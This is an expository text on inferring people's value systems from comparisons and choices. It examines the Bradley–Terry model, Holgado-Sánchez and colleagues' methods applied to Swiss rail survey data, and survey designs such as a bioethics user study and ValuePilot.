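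Designers usually limit the scores. In the 2026 paper on societies, the networks for the firefighter simulation can only give each step a score between −1 and 1. The networks for a driving simulation have no built-in limit, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cut the scores off at −100 and 100 to prevent numerical overflow. Both limits keep the scores manageable, but neither measures how much more comfortable one trip is than another.

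When people disagree about a pair, by contrast, the gap stays finite. If three out of four passengers find the direct train more comfortable, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Everyone agrees on which option is cheaper, so the cheapness scores may spread much further apart than the comfort scores. Suppose a passenger's true exchange rate calls for equal weights, but training has tripled the cheapness scores. The weights that describe the same passenger are now 0.25 for cheapness and 0.75 for comfort. A value can therefore get a low weight because people agree about what it means.

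Inconsistent answers also affect the weights directly. A passenger might choose repeatedly between a fast trip and a cheap one, where the fast trip leads by 2 on speed and the cheap trip leads by 2 on cheapness. With a weight of w on speed, the gap between the totals is 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. If she picks the fast trip 80 per cent of the time, her answers fit a weight of about 0.85. If she is tired and picks it only 60 per cent of the time, the weight drops to 0.60. The program has no separate number for how carefully someone answers, and it can't shrink all the weights for a less reliable respondent because they must sum to one. Careless answers can therefore look like more balanced priorities.

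### Answers that carry strength

The 2026 paper on agents deals with the missing scale by using graded answers, and assumes that each answer y follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The formula then expresses the strength of a preference rather than the probability of a choice. An answer of 0.57 for efficiency means that the city route leads by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.3, not that the expert would choose it in 57 out of 100 trials. The answer of 0.31 for sustainability means that the city route trails by 0.8.

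With such answers, the loss is lowest when p equals y. The scores no longer keep moving apart, because too wide a gap increases the loss. Such answers also remove the ambiguity in the counterexample, because an expert comparing C with A on the second value would answer 0.57 if C's score were 0.3 and 0.67 if it were 0.7. The program can therefore learn the grounding first and the weights afterwards.

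Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues support this order of work with three propositions.

Under **Proposition 1**, the learned scores for one value equal the true scores plus a constant if four conditions hold: the graded answers follow exactly from some true alignment function, the network can represent this function, training reaches the lowest possible loss, and a chain of compared pairs links any two options in the data. Each answer fixes the gap between two options' scores, and the chain lets the program add up these gaps for options that nobody compared directly. Without a chain, the data could consist of two sets of trips with no comparisons between them, and all the scores in one set could move up or down relative to the other.

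**Proposition 2** is about combining values. Suppose each value's learned scores equal its true scores multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. If the factor is the same for all values, the learned and true scores rank the options identically under any set of weights. The constants may differ between values because each one shifts every option's total by the same amount. The factor has to be shared because doubling one value's scores doubles that value's influence, just as doubling the fuel unit halved the influence of sustainability. Proposition 1 satisfies this condition with a factor of 1.

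**Proposition 3** extends the result to options outside the data. It requires the true and learned scores to be weighted sums of k features, with no added constant. If the data contain exact graded answers about all pairs among k + 1 well-chosen options, training to the lowest loss recovers the whole score function.

An example with two features shows what "well-chosen" means. Suppose a trip's comfort score is −a times the number of changes minus b times the headway in hours, and the program has to find a and b. Trip 1 is direct and runs every two hours, trip 2 is direct and runs hourly, and trip 3 has one change and runs every fifteen minutes. An expert compares trip 2 with trip 1 and answers 0.69, which means that trip 2's score is 0.8 higher. These trips differ only by one hour of headway, so b is 0.8. The expert then compares trip 1 with trip 3 and answers 0.40, which means that trip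 1's score is 0.4 lower. Relative to trip 3, trip 1's score gains a because it has no change and loses 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4, because its headway is longer. So a − 1.4 = −0.4, and a is 1.

Three options are enough for two features here, but three direct trains would not have been, however many comparisons the expert made, because the data would not show the effect of changing trains. To rule out such cases, the table of the options' features, plus a column of ones, must have rank k + 1, where k is the number of features.

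All three results depend on exact answers, and small errors matter most when the answer is near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.54 changes the gap by 0.16, but moving from 0.95 to 0.99 changes it by about 1.7. An expert who is sure that one trip is far more comfortable probably can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.99, so questions about fairly similar options should give more reliable scores. Researchers also don't normally know whether comfort is linear in the recorded features, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real datasets would need many more than k + 1 comparisons. Their simulations used 7,000 or 10,000 for each value.

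Graded answers about the values don't guarantee that the weights can be recovered either. To infer an agent's weights from behaviour, the program adjusts them until a simulated agent makes the same moves about as often as the observed one. If two values tend to rise and fall together, several sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. One simulated driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 instead, which still reproduced the driver's routes.

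### Converting ratings into strengths

The ratings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest as a substitute for graded answers run from 1 to some maximum. For two options e and e′, the program calculates

y = exp(rating of e) / (exp(rating of e) + exp(rating of e′)).

Ratings of 4 and 3 give an answer of 0.73. Converting 0.73 back into a gap gives 1, the difference between the ratings, so the program in effect uses the ratings themselves as scores. Someone who rates the same two trips 8 and 6 on a ten-point scale produces an answer of 0.88 and a gap of 2, although their opinion may not have changed.

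What the weights mean then depends on the choice of scale. If every value has a five-point scale, equal weights mean that the person would give up one point of comfort for one point of cheapness. This exchange rate is sensible only if a point represents the same amount throughout each scale. If people avoid extreme ratings, or use the full range for comfort but only the middle for cost, the gaps between their ratings will reflect these habits. Proposition 2 requires a common factor across values, which using the same numbers on every form does not guarantee.

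Ratings also require some of the effort that comparisons were supposed to avoid, but a few experts can rate a sample of options and the network can then score the rest.

### When agents disagree

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention in a footnote that graded answers can also come from combining several people's simple answers. If 14 out of 20 passengers find the direct train more comfortable than the alternative, the program could record y as 0.7. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a lead of about 0.85.

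As with Thurstone's pooled students, the number doesn't show whether everyone wavers or a minority firmly disagrees. Here this ambiguity also affects the weights, because the program treats a larger majority as a larger difference in comfort. It therefore assigns a wider gap to a trivial difference that everyone notices, such as one franc on a fare, than to a large difference that divides people.

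This interpretation follows from fitting one score per option to the answers of people who disagree, even if nobody chooses it. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for information that influences people's answers but is missing from the data the model receives. Both the respondent's identity and the purpose of a trip can be hidden context.

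Hidden context can change the order of the options as well as the gaps between them. Suppose 100 passengers each compare an express train, a regional train and a coach in all three pairs. Fifty-five rank the express first, the regional train second and the coach last. The other 45 object to the express fare and rank the regional train first, the coach second and the express last.

| Option | Share of votes against the other two, on average | Fitted score |
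|---|---|---|
| Regional train | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| Express | 55% | 0.99 |
| Coach | 22.5% | 0 |

The express beats both the regional train and the coach by 55 votes to 45. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the regional train first, with a 0.63 probability of beating the express, because the regional train beats the coach by 100 to 0. When every pair has the same number of answers, the fitted scores always rank the options by average vote share, as does the voting rule called the Borda count. If the operator withdrew the coach, which is nobody's favourite, the express would come first, with a fitted score 0.2 higher than the regional train's.

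The regional train may still be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But choosing it means deciding how to settle a disagreement, and here the fitting formula determines that choice without any discussion. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score, so that the disagreement remains visible.

Keeping a separate record for each passenger can also solve this problem. With a suitable grounding, the assignment step can put the 55 passengers in one group and the other 45 in another, and each group's weights can then reproduce that group's ranking. This works less well if the hidden context varies within one person's record, for example if they answer some questions with a business trip in mind and others while planning a holiday.

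The groups have separate weights but share the alignment functions, so the model can't capture a disagreement between them about what a value means. Suppose that 55 per cent of passengers find direct trains more comfortable and 45 per cent find frequent ones more comfortable. If the comfort scores follow these shares, the direct train scores only 0.2 higher. For a passenger who cares only about comfort and always chooses the direct train, the model then predicts that choice with a probability of only 0.55, even with all the weight on comfort.

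## A worked case: rail travellers in Switzerland

The Swiss rail data come from a questionnaire about fares and timetables, which transport researchers designed to find out how many francs people would pay to save an hour. The passengers were not asked about their values. About two decades later, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 3,492 choices from the data, nine from each of 388 passengers, to learn value systems.

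### The survey behind the data

Published sources disagree about where the data come from. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues credit a 2002 report by the transport researchers Vrtic and Axhausen on the introduction of tilting trains. So does the help page in Apollo, a free program for analysing choices that includes the data. But the program's manual, *Apollo* (Hess and Palma, 2021), credits a different study, *Income and distance elasticities of values of travel time savings* (Axhausen, Hess and colleagues, 2008), which estimated what travel time is worth to Swiss travellers.

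The dataset's details fit the second study. Vrtic and Axhausen write in *Forecast based on different data types* that participants in the tilting-train survey made eight choices each and that six attributes described each rail route. The dataset has nine choices per person and four attributes: travel time, fare, number of changes and headway. Axhausen and colleagues used the same four attributes and collected 3,501 choices between rail routes from rail users. At nine choices each, that makes 389 people, one more than in the dataset. The shares of commuting, shopping, business and leisure trips also agree to the nearest percentage point. Hess, Erath and Axhausen (2008) pooled four Swiss surveys in *Zeitwerte im Personenverkehr* and treated these two as separate datasets.

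Axhausen and colleagues recruited participants through a telephone survey in which the Swiss Federal Railways interviews some 17,000 people a year about their recent trips. At the end of the call, the interviewer asked whether the person would take part in a further survey. The researchers favoured volunteers who had made long trips or business trips, because such trips are rare, and sent out the forms 7 to 25 weeks after the call. Of the recipients, 53 per cent replied.

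The 1,225 people who replied, some of them car drivers, were better educated than the Swiss population and more attached to the railways. For example, 47 per cent had a half-fare card, against 35 per cent in the national travel survey. In *Time is money*, an early report on the same survey, König, Abay and Axhausen (2003) suspect that an invitation on behalf of a railway company appeals most to people interested in railways.

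### Building the questions

Each person's questions started from a trip that they had described on the phone. A design fixed in advance set the values for each trip on the form as percentages of those the person had reported. If the real journey took 40 minutes, for instance, a level of 75 per cent would give a trip of 30 minutes. Passengers could therefore picture the options, but no two of them saw the same ones. Swiss researchers still build questions around respondents' own trips, as Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues (2026) did in *Stated preference survey 2025 on mode, route and departure time choices*.

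The design was orthogonal: the attributes varied independently across the questions, so an invented trip could be slow and expensive, or fast and cheap. On real journeys, fares and travel times tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which one put someone off. Because of this problem, Vrtic and Axhausen could not estimate the effect of the fare when they analysed observed trips.

König and colleagues then removed questions in which one trip dominated the other, since the answers don't show how people trade one attribute for another. In every remaining question, passengers had to give something up, so a model can't gain accuracy on these data from questions with an obvious answer. The removal also lost the researchers a check on careless answers, because someone who chooses a slower and more expensive trip with more changes and a longer wait probably wasn't reading the question.

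Two pre-tests showed how much the results can depend on the layout of the form. In the questions for car drivers, König and colleagues first gave the congested part of a journey as a percentage. The answers implied that drivers would pay 123 francs to save an hour in congested traffic, but only 39 francs to save an hour on an open road. When the form gave the congested part in minutes, the figures were 100 and 28 francs. In the main survey, the form listed the total, congested and uncongested minutes separately, and the figures were 40 and 33 francs. König and colleagues concluded that people had misread the earlier versions, for example by adding the congested minutes to the total. If so, value weights fitted to the first pre-test would have exaggerated how much drivers dislike congestion.

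The researchers also changed the price of saving time in the choices they offered. In the first pre-test, drivers could save time at an average of 59 francs an hour, and their answers implied that an hour was worth 48 francs to them. By the main survey, the average price had fallen to 35 francs and the estimated value to 31. The layout had also changed, so the new prices may not explain the whole drop in the estimate, but König and colleagues warn that badly chosen trade-offs can distort the result.

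### From a tick to a record

The table shows a sample question about rail routes from the main survey. The last column shows what Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method would record if a passenger ticked the second trip, where e is the first trip and e′ is the second.

| | First trip | Second trip | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | Time efficiency: 0 (second trip) |
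| Fare | 20 francs | 23 francs | Cost efficiency: 1 (first trip) |
| Headway and changes | Every 15 minutes, 1 change | Every 30 minutes, no change | Comfort: left open |
| Passenger's tick | | ✓ | Overall: 0 (second trip) |

The form had one box per trip and none for "equal". The output of Apollo's *DFT_route_choice* (2025) confirms that each question had exactly two possible answers, because a model that gives every available answer the same probability has a log-likelihood of −2420.47, which is 3,492 times the logarithm of one half. A passenger with no preference still had to tick one of the trips, so the overall comparisons contain no ties, but some of the recorded preferences may be arbitrary choices.

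Only the last row of the table comes from the passenger. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues filled in the other three with simple rules: a shorter trip is more time-efficient, a cheaper trip is more cost-efficient, and a trip is more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the sample question neither trip is better on both, so this pair is among the 28 per cent whose order for comfort they left to the model.

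All 388 "agents" gave alignment answers that followed these same three rules, so they could not disagree. The paper's perfect coherence of 1 therefore shows only that the networks can recover the rules from the four attributes, not whether Swiss passengers agree about comfort.

The tilting-train survey also described each train's rolling stock, which Vrtic and Axhausen treated as the comfort attribute. When people chose between car and train, their answers implied that they would pay about 6 francs more for a seat in an intercity train than in a regional one. So two research teams working on Swiss rail travel have used "comfort" for different things, and a passenger who thinks of comfort as seats and noise would probably agree with Vrtic and Axhausen.

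Even within the narrower definition, passengers' choices contain information about the open cases. Axhausen and colleagues fitted a conventional choice model, which estimates the effect of each attribute directly in its own units. At the average income and trip length for each purpose, travellers would pay these amounts:

| Trip purpose | To save an hour on public transport | To shorten the headway by an hour | To avoid one change |
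|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 49.57 francs | 14.88 francs | 7.85 francs |
| Commuting | 27.81 francs | 11.18 francs | 4.89 francs |
| Leisure | 21.84 francs | 13.38 francs | 7.32 francs |
| Shopping | 17.73 francs | 8.48 francs | 3.52 francs |

For a leisure traveller, avoiding a change is worth as much as cutting the headway by about 33 minutes (7.32 divided by 13.38, in hours). In the sample question, the second trip saves one change and adds 15 minutes of headway, so it is about 4 francs better on the two attributes that make up comfort. It is also better for the other three travel purposes, where one change is worth between 25 and 32 minutes of headway. These ratios come from overall choices rather than judgements of comfort, but they suggest a more definite starting point than leaving 28 per cent of the pairs to the network.

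### How many choices the model reproduces

With a single value system for everybody, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices, or a little over seven of each passenger's nine. Three value systems raised this to 84.5 per cent. The table compares these figures with those of the paper's other models.

| Model | Value systems | Choices reproduced | Coherence for time, cost and comfort |
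|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to the choices alone | 1 | 96.4% | About 0.5 or lower for each |
| Joint fit with a small fixed penalty | 1 | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Joint fit with a small fixed penalty | 3 | 86.4% | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |
| Joint fit with a growing penalty (main method) | 3 | 84.5% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Joint fit with a growing penalty (main method) | 1 | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Grounding first, weights second | 1 | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |

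Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the 96.4 per cent that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, and they present their method as a compromise between accuracy and explanation. The figure may also be explained by memorisation. The unrestricted model has no groups, so it uses one scoring function for everyone. If passengers differ in how they weigh time against money, a single function should struggle to reproduce nearly all of their choices without memorising them. The three networks have roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers between them, and the model had 3,492 two-way choices to fit. Every passenger saw different trips, so the model could often learn one passenger's answer without contradicting anyone else's.

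Testing the model on choices left out of the fitting would show whether it generalises or has only memorised the data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe no such test for the rail data, and apparently scored every model on the choices used to fit it. They repeated the main experiments ten times from different random starting points, and the representativeness hardly varied. This shows that the program finds a similar solution each time it gets the same data, but how well the value systems would predict a new choice by the same passenger remains unknown.

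Memorising may also have helped the restricted model. Its single value system puts 99 per cent of the weight on comfort, so it almost always predicts the trip with the higher comfort score. In the open pairs, the comfort network can learn to reproduce the passengers' choices, using the fare and the travel time if that helps. If the model got 95 per cent of these pairs right, about as many as the unrestricted network gets overall, it would need to get only 75 per cent of the rest right to reach 80.7 per cent. The two-stage version also scores 75.0 per cent, so the whole advantage of joint fitting could come from pairs in which comfort had no fixed meaning.

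The comparison also shows that using the growing penalty to preserve the labels' meaning worsens the fit by 8.8 percentage points for one value system and 1.9 points for three.

The version with a small fixed penalty fits worse with three value systems than with one, which is odd because three identical systems would fit as well as one. The likely reason is that the three-system version had less training. In the main experiment, single-system runs had 5,000 rounds of adjustment, while each candidate with several systems had around 1,000, because the program splits training among the candidates in its memory. If the same was true here, some of the differences in the table are due to the length of training, and the main method's gain from three value systems might be larger with equal training.

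### Three groups of passengers

The main method's three groups look like this, averaged over the ten runs:

| Leading value | Passengers | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Choices reproduced | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
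| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The value systems are clearly distinct. Their conciseness is 0.429, meaning that even the two most similar ones disagree on about 43 per cent of pairs. (The paper's text gives 46.1 per cent, but only 0.429 is consistent with the reported ratio of conciseness to error.) Two groups scored best on that ratio, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because two reproduced only 81.5 per cent of the choices.

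Going from one value system to three gained 3.8 percentage points, or about one more matched answer for every three passengers. Part of this gain could be luck, because the program assigns each passenger to the group that best fits their nine answers and is then scored on those same answers. If a passenger ticked boxes at random and two value systems disagreed on four of the nine pairs, either system alone would match 50 per cent of the answers on average, but the better of the two would match 58 per cent. The effect is much smaller for careful respondents. If someone follows one of the systems but slips on one question in five, having the second system available adds only about 0.6 points. The gain therefore probably reflects some real differences between passengers, but how much depends on how carefully they filled in the form.

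Better evidence comes from the purpose of each trip, which the survey recorded but the program never received. Business trips were 142.7 per cent more common in the time group than among all passengers. The group included about 20 business travellers, compared with an expected 8 in a random group of the same size, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

The corresponding result for shopping is much weaker. Shopping trips are 92.3 per cent more common in the cost group, but this means about six shoppers where three would be expected. A random group of 38 passengers would include at least six shoppers about one time in thirteen. The cost group also had less access to a car and a household income 9.4 per cent below average, which fits the idea that its members watch their spending.

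Axhausen and colleagues found the same pattern in francs: business travellers would pay the most to save an hour and shoppers the least. Since their estimates rest partly on the same answers, this doesn't count as independent confirmation. It does suggest a different explanation, though. The average business trip in their survey was 98 kilometres long and the average shopping trip 14, and people will pay more per hour saved on longer trips. In their model, the value of an hour on public transport for shoppers grows with distance to the power of 0.394 (0.5949 for the falling importance of cost, minus 0.2009 for the falling importance of time). Over 98 kilometres it would reach

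17.73 × (97.64/14.18)^0.394 ≈ 38 francs,

compared with about 50 francs for business travellers. Few people go that far to shop, so this stretches the model, but by this calculation distance accounts for more than half of the gap between the two purposes. The 88 passengers in the time group may thus include many people who were asked about long journeys and who would put comfort or cost first on a short one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared the groups by income, access to a car and trip purpose, but not by distance.

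The sample overrepresents long trips and people with high incomes, so we can't infer from the sizes of the groups how many Swiss passengers put comfort, time or cost first. When Axhausen and colleagues adjusted their estimates to the national distribution of incomes and trip lengths, the value of an hour on public transport fell from 50 to 25 francs for business travellers and from 22 to 12 francs for leisure travellers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues made no such adjustment.

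One also cannot convert the weights into prices, because the scores have no fixed units. The weight of 0.92 on comfort could mean that the 262 passengers care little about fares, or that the comfort network has learned to take fares into account, and it is hard to tell which. The paper lists the difficulty of interpreting the learned groundings among its limitations.

The groups also depend on how strictly the program enforces the rules for the three values. In the run with three value systems and a small fixed penalty, one group of 166 passengers gave cost and comfort almost equal weight (0.50 and 0.49), a group of 149 put comfort first, and a group of 73 put cost first. The cost group was nearly twice its earlier size and no group put time first any more, although the 388 passengers' answers were the same.

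## Asking people what a value means in a given setting

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not collect alignment comparisons from people in any of their three papers. They derived the comparisons for the rail data from trip attributes, and the respondents in both 2026 papers are simulated. Anyone who wants to use the method on a real population therefore has to decide whom to ask and what to ask them, and the questions in most surveys about values don't produce the data it needs.

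### Fairness, importance and preference

Suppose a hospital ward has to choose a rota for next month's night shifts. Under the equal rota, every nurse works four nights. Under the repayment rota, nurses who covered for colleagues last month work two nights, and the colleagues they covered for work six. The repayment rota is also more flexible, since nurses can go on swapping shifts and settle up later. One could ask each nurse any of these questions:

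- Which rota is fairer? (an alignment comparison)
- Which matters more to you, fairness or flexibility? (an importance question)
- Which rota would you rather have? (an overall comparison)

Two nurses, Anna and Ben, both say fairness matters more. But Anna finds the equal rota fairer because everyone does the same amount of work, while Ben finds the repayment rota fairer because people who helped out get something back. A program given only their answers about importance can't tell them apart or work out which rota either of them considers fair. Their overall comparisons of the rotas don't settle this either, because if Ben prefers the repayment rota, he may think it fair, like the flexibility, or want the rest after covering a lot of shifts last month.

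Established value surveys mostly ask about importance. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey, for example, people rate each value on a long list as a guiding principle in their lives. Many respondents rate nearly everything as important. Best–worst scaling prevents this by showing a few values at a time and asking for the most and the least important. With four values on a card, the two answers show the order of five of the six pairs, all except the pair made up of the two values not chosen. This gives a sharper ranking of the values, but still no information about rotas.

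Besides detaching priorities from context, such direct questions often get incomplete and hypothetical answers, according to Liscio and colleagues. Putting the context into the question only partly solves this. The questionnaire in *ValueCompass* (2024) describes a health care scenario and asks how far the respondent agrees that AI assistants should align with values such as "Capable", "Authority" and "Wealth", on a scale from −2 to 2 with an extra option for "Irrelevant". The answers show which values people want an assistant to follow in that scenario, but not what following them would involve. Finding that out would require showing people two things the assistant might do and asking which is, say, more capable.

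### Experts or everyone

In the 2026 paper on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that experts supply the alignment comparisons. In the other two papers, every agent supplies its own.

Using experts spares everyone else a lot of questions. Experts may also know more about the options. A surgeon, for example, can predict better than most patients how an operation will affect mobility. But an alignment comparison also requires a judgement about what counts as serving the value. Surgical training doesn't settle whether two more years of life with constant pain are a benefit, and the patient may see it differently.

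The larger problem with relying on experts is that the data leaves out disagreement among everyone else. If the ward manager decides which rotas are fair, the program can't learn that Ben means something else by "fair".

In the 2026 paper on agents, learning the grounding and learning the weights are separate tasks, so a designer could combine sources, getting the grounding from questionnaires and the weights from behaviour. The questionnaires could also combine groups of respondents. Experts could make most of the comparisons while everyone answers a small common set, which would show whether the experts' meaning fits the people it will describe.

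### A study of medical ethics

The most detailed plan for asking people what values mean comes from a hospital in Barcelona. In a 2024 workshop paper, *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues set out to define four principles: beneficence (benefiting the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice (treating patients fairly).

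They began by talking to three doctors at the Hospital del Mar over several months. The discussions produced 13 variables that describe a patient, including age, frailty, discomfort and the ability to manage daily tasks. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the researchers propose scoring an action by how it changes these variables:

alignment = G(g₁(c₁, c₁′) + … + gₙ(cₙ, cₙ′)).

Here cᵢ and cᵢ′ are the values of a variable before and after the action, gᵢ turns the change into points, and G converts the total into a score. In the simplest version the points are just the size of the improvement. If discomfort falls from level 3 to level 1 while frailty rises from level 1 to level 2, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. That version treats one level of frailty as exactly as bad as one level of discomfort, which is the kind of judgement that ought to come from the doctors. Working out better functions in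 conversation took a lot of time and would have captured only three people's views, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a questionnaire study:

1. Five medical professionals review 75 real cases, 15 each. They look for actions that might promote one principle while demoting another, and name the variables that matter.
2. The researchers vary those variables to create 150 synthetic cases.
3. Ten doctors and nurses each read 15 cases, including the diagnosis and a proposed action, and predict how the patient's variables would change.
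4. Each of the ten then reads 45 other cases, which now include the predicted changes but omit the diagnosis. For each principle, they mark whether the action promotes it, demotes it or doesn't affect it, or that they don't know.

Each case gets one prediction and three judgements, for a total of 450 judgements per principle. Separating prediction from judgement is a good idea because the people who judge beneficence don't also have to guess what the treatment will do. Patients could in principle fill in the second questionnaire, but the plan includes only doctors and nurses.

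Because the diagnosis is hidden from the judges, we can't tell whether seeing it would have changed their answers. The researchers and the doctors they worked with suspect that the diagnosis is irrelevant to the principles once the variables are known.

The participants judge one case at a time, so a program that learns from comparisons would have to construct the pairs. An action that promotes beneficence ranks above one that leaves it unaffected, and both rank above one that demotes it. If a nurse uses each of these labels for 15 of her 45 cases, her answers order 675 of the 990 possible pairs. The labels are too coarse to order the other 315, in which both cases have the same label. It would be wrong to record these pairs as ties, since a hip replacement and a painkiller may both benefit a patient, but to very different degrees. The pairs also compare one patient's treatment with another's,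 whereas a doctor needs to compare two treatments for the same patient, and that comparison has to come from the fitted function.

An evolutionary search program finds the function by trying out arithmetic formulas made of the variables, whole numbers and the four basic operations. It codes the answers as 1, 0 and −1 and looks for a formula that predicts them well, with a penalty for every operation. The result should be easier to read than a neural network. However, the published list of what a formula may contain includes the participant's own answer. If the program followed that list, it would choose the answer by itself as the formula, because it fits perfectly and needs no operations, but this formula would be useless for a new case. Including the answer is presumably a mistake, and leaving it out of the list fixes the problem.

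The choice of variables causes a more serious problem for autonomy. The doctors named three norms, which were to inform patients about their treatment, respect their wishes and not pressure them. The three yes-or-no variables meant to represent these norms record whether the patient understood the instructions, received information about the treatments and decided without pressure. None of them records whether anybody followed the patient's wishes. If an informed patient freely refuses surgery and the surgeon operates anyway, all three variables are "yes", just as they would be if the surgeon had respected the refusal. Any formula built from these variables therefore gives the same result in both cases, however many people answer the questionnaire.

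The researchers found no suitable variables for justice, partly because it depends on how other patients are treated. They hope the participants' answers will suggest some.

The paper describes a planned study and contains no answers from participants, although its abstract and conclusion refer to the study as conducted. A follow-up, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), briefly describes an algorithm and also reports no results from participants. The algorithm uses regression to estimate how well an action serves each principle on average, from −1 to 1. If an operation has an 80 per cent chance of scoring 0.9 for beneficence and a 20 per cent chance of scoring −0.6, its expected score is 0.6. The algorithm then discards any action if another scores at least as high on all four principles and higher on at least one.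 A user picks from the remaining actions, so the procedure needs alignment scores but no value weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite this line of work as inferring alignment functions from user studies. The two papers themselves offer a design for such a study and a method for analysing it.

### Choices with written reasons

People who explain a choice often mention a value. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to evaluate six energy policies and give their reasons. The policies included having residents generate their own energy and leaving matters to the market. Siebert, Liscio and co-authors used the survey to estimate how each participant ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

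A resident might support local generation and write that it will lower her bills. Her choice alone suggests that she cares about self-determination, but her reason suggests that she cares about cost-effectiveness. According to Liscio and colleagues, the estimation methods give priority to the reason in such cases. The argument is that when people deliberate about a choice, their justification shows their values more directly than the choice does. But people can also give a reason because it sounds respectable.

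*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) adds a way to deal with inconsistencies between participants' choices and reasons while the consultation is still running and the program can go back to the participant. The code that Liscio, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) published for it contains five estimation methods and uses a Dutch language model to detect values in the written reasons. It also contains three strategies for choosing which texts to examine next: at random, where the language model is least certain, or based on the estimated value preferences.

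A follow-up question is useful because an odd estimate can have several causes. Liscio and colleagues, in their framework for value inference, imagine a participant called Amber whose estimated value system differs sharply from the society's. The list of values may lack one that she cares about, the program may have inferred the wrong values from her behaviour, or the society's value system may need correcting. A software agent could ask her why she supported a particular proposal, which is a more concrete question than how much she values freedom.

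We can also learn something about grounding from people's reasons, since a resident who calls local generation cheap has connected a value to an option. However, the energy survey data only codes this connection as 1 if the value is relevant to the policy and 0 if it isn't. "Nature and landscape" could be relevant to a wind park because the park reduces emissions or because it spoils the view. An alignment comparison would show which of these the resident meant.

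### Importance ratings with scores from elsewhere

Another approach is to ask people how important each value is to them and get the meaning of the values from another source. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to rate the importance of curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness from 0 to 1. Participants could revise their ratings after three practice questions. They then ranked the possible actions in 11 domestic scenarios.

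A network that Luo and colleagues had trained on 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions scored how well an action served a value, and the participants never judged this themselves. GPT-4 wrote the training scenarios and scored each action from −1 to 1 on each value, and four reviewers with backgrounds in AI and psychology removed implausible or inconsistent entries. The shared grounding therefore comes mostly from a language model, with some human correction.

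Because people are assumed to avoid extreme answers, the program stretches their importance ratings with a formula that turns 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.73 and 0.27. If a participant rates security one and a half times as highly as curiosity, security ends up with 2.7 times the weight of curiosity. The designer therefore sets part of the exchange rate between the two values, as with the scales discussed earlier.

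| Method | Similarity to participants' rankings | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, given the same ratings and two worked examples | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without the importance ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The similarity measure compares the top action in the two rankings, then the top two, and so on, and averages the overlaps. Because the complete lists always overlap fully, even a random ranking of ten actions would score 55 per cent on average. The 73 per cent is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the importance ratings clearly helped. Without them, the program correctly predicted the first choice about 14 percentage points less often.

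It still missed more than half of the first choices, and the data can't show why. A participant may have considered a different action more intimate than GPT-4 did, the network may have misjudged the action, or the participant may have had a reason unrelated to the six values. Alignment comparisons from the 40 participants would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Participants were also told to let their stated values guide their rankings, so the ratings may predict their ordinary decisions less well.

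### Does a society share one grounding?

ValuePilot relies on a shared grounding, as do the methods of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who give both a sociological and a practical argument for assuming one.

The 2025 paper's sociological argument is that people learn values from the society around them, so members of one society should understand those values similarly. But the paper also uses upbringing and culture to explain why members of the same social group should have similar value systems. If groups can pass on different priorities, they can presumably pass on different meanings too. Growing up on a farm might affect what someone means by respect for nature as well as how much they care about it.

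The practical argument for a shared grounding is that people's weights can't be compared without one. According to the 2026 paper on agents, a shared grounding makes such comparisons easier, while Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call it necessary in the 2026 paper on societies. This is a reason to want a shared grounding, but it has no bearing on whether one exists.

Wrongly assuming that people share a meaning of a value can reverse the conclusion about a person. Suppose the program adopts Anna's meaning of fairness, so the equal rota scores 1 for fairness and 0 for flexibility, and the repayment rota scores 0 for fairness and 1 for flexibility. Ben chooses the repayment rota. The program can reproduce his choice only with a weight below 0.5 on fairness, so it describes him as putting flexibility first. But by Ben's own meaning of fairness, the repayment rota is better on both values, so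 he could have chosen it even if he cared about almost nothing except fairness.

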